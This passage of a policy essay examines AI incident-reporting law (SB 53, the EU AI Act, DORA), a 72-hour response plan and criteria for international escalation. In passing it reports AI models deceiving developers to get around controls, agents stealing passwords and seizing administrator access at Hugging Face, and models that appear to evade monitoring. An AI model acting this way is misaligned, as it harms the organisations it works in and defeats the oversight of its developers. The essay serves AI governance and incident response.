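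Waiting for harm before acting is like waiting for a stroke to cause permanent disability before calling an ambulance. The researchers found one clear exception, a provision in SB 53 that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The AI Act partly exempts violations of fundamental rights from the need to show harm, but developers have no obvious way to check their logs for such violations.

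SB 53's thresholds leave another gap, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A security breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users, an example from Gomez and colleagues, could fall below both limits. DORA again offers a compromise. Its criteria include whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients or 10% of users, lasts more than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000.

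Many small harms can also add up even when none qualifies on its own. DORA requires banks to combine related incidents that have the same cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no such rule. The AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but does not specify when a developer should count cases together. A large group of individually minor images might therefore not trigger any deadline.

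### The case for reporting deadlines

A report that arrives too late for the first victims can still prevent harm elsewhere. OpenAI's public announcement in July, for example, prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own incidents. An organisation that learns an agent has stolen its passwords can replace them. A regulator that receives reports from several companies may notice a shared weakness that each company sees only once.

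These benefits depend on the warning reaching someone who can use it. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, and California will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank and keeps attack methods from spreading. But the deadline helps another developer with the same flaw only if the state quickly passes on the relevant part of the report.

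Reporting deadlines may also speed up the response indirectly. A company that must report within 72 hours needs someone who can recognise an incident, staff who know whom to tell, and a record of when each step happened. It needs the same things to contain the incident. This effect is plausible, but the laws are too new for anyone to have measured it. The hospital programmes offer only limited support for it, because they timed the treatment itself rather than a report, and they also told staff how to shorten the delay.

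One objection is that reports take skilled people away from containing the incident. A short first notice reduces this problem, and the AI Act allows the initial report to be incomplete. Under the EU code, updates are then due at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. Early accounts are often wrong, so giving the warning first and the explanation later also makes the final report more reliable.

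The larger objection is that lawmakers have set deadlines for reporting harm rather than containing it, so a developer can meet them in full while the harm continues. A single legal time limit for containment would not work well either, because an hour is far too long for a malicious software package and may be too short to withdraw a service that hospitals depend on. Lawmakers could instead require developers to set containment targets for different kinds of incident, publish how often they meet them and explain their worst delays, which would be closer to what shortened the wait for stroke patients.

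### The first 72 hours

In three days, a developer can settle on a convenient explanation before any outsider has seen the evidence. A plan for those days could divide the work among the developer, an independent evaluator and public officials.

In the first hours only the developer can act. It should pause the affected part of the system where possible, secure the logs and model versions, and try to reproduce the behaviour. It should also check whether anyone outside received something dangerous, such as working instructions for an attack. At this stage it can report what happened without explaining why.

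An independent evaluator with secure access to the same evidence should then test the developer's account. The developer knows its system best but has the most to lose from an alarming conclusion. In a useful preliminary report, investigators would separate observations from inferences, state their confidence in each explanation and record where they disagree. For instance, if a model seems to have evaded monitoring, they could report that while noting that faulty logging might have produced the same pattern.

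Experts can estimate the danger, but officials have to decide how much disruption the public should accept, such as losing access to a widely used model. They may also need to warn other developers or foreign governments. By the third day, rumours and unexplained restrictions will often force officials to speak publicly. The public then needs to know what has been paused, who is investigating and when the next update will come. Details that would help someone repeat an attack should go only to people who need them to repair the damage.

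Before an incident, evaluators need contracts and security clearance, and officials need legal authority to act on incomplete evidence. Helsinki's results also support preparing in advance, since stroke patients waited longest when staff had no time to prepare.

The plan should also not treat 72 hours as the time allowed for containment. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents entered the company's systems, gained administrator access and lost it in less than 72 hours.

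### When other countries need to know

Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. The criteria are whether AI contributed to the event, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it. Depending on these, the outcome is international coordination, a shared warning or no international action. The framework also groups incidents with a common cause, so that many small cases can count as one large one.

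The researchers propose that three kinds of event trigger escalation before any harm is confirmed: a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, someone stealing a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its system. They borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose member states must report even a single case of smallpox. They consider early escalation justified if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences.

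The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued warnings about two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The framework worked best on sudden events with an obvious link to AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The researchers escalated sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots only after grouping many cases together. The severity scale also fitted these harms badly, because both scored 3 out of 5 in several categories and there was no way to add the scores up. Ten cases chosen and judged by the framework's own designers cannot show how reliable it would be in practice. The criteria also address whether to escalate more than how fast.

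The hardest cases have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to disempower the user, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Harm of this kind is always present somewhere, so developers would be escalating constantly if every occurrence triggered a response, and would never escalate if they waited for a distinct incident.

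For such harms, the researchers suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. They could then escalate when the rate, severity or spread of harm changes abnormally. This would give a gradual problem a start date for measuring response time.

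A tolerance can also make a bad situation look normal. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful when monitoring starts, a stable 0.1% would never raise an alarm, even with hundreds of millions of users. Developers would need a limit on total harm as well as on its growth, and someone else should probably set it.
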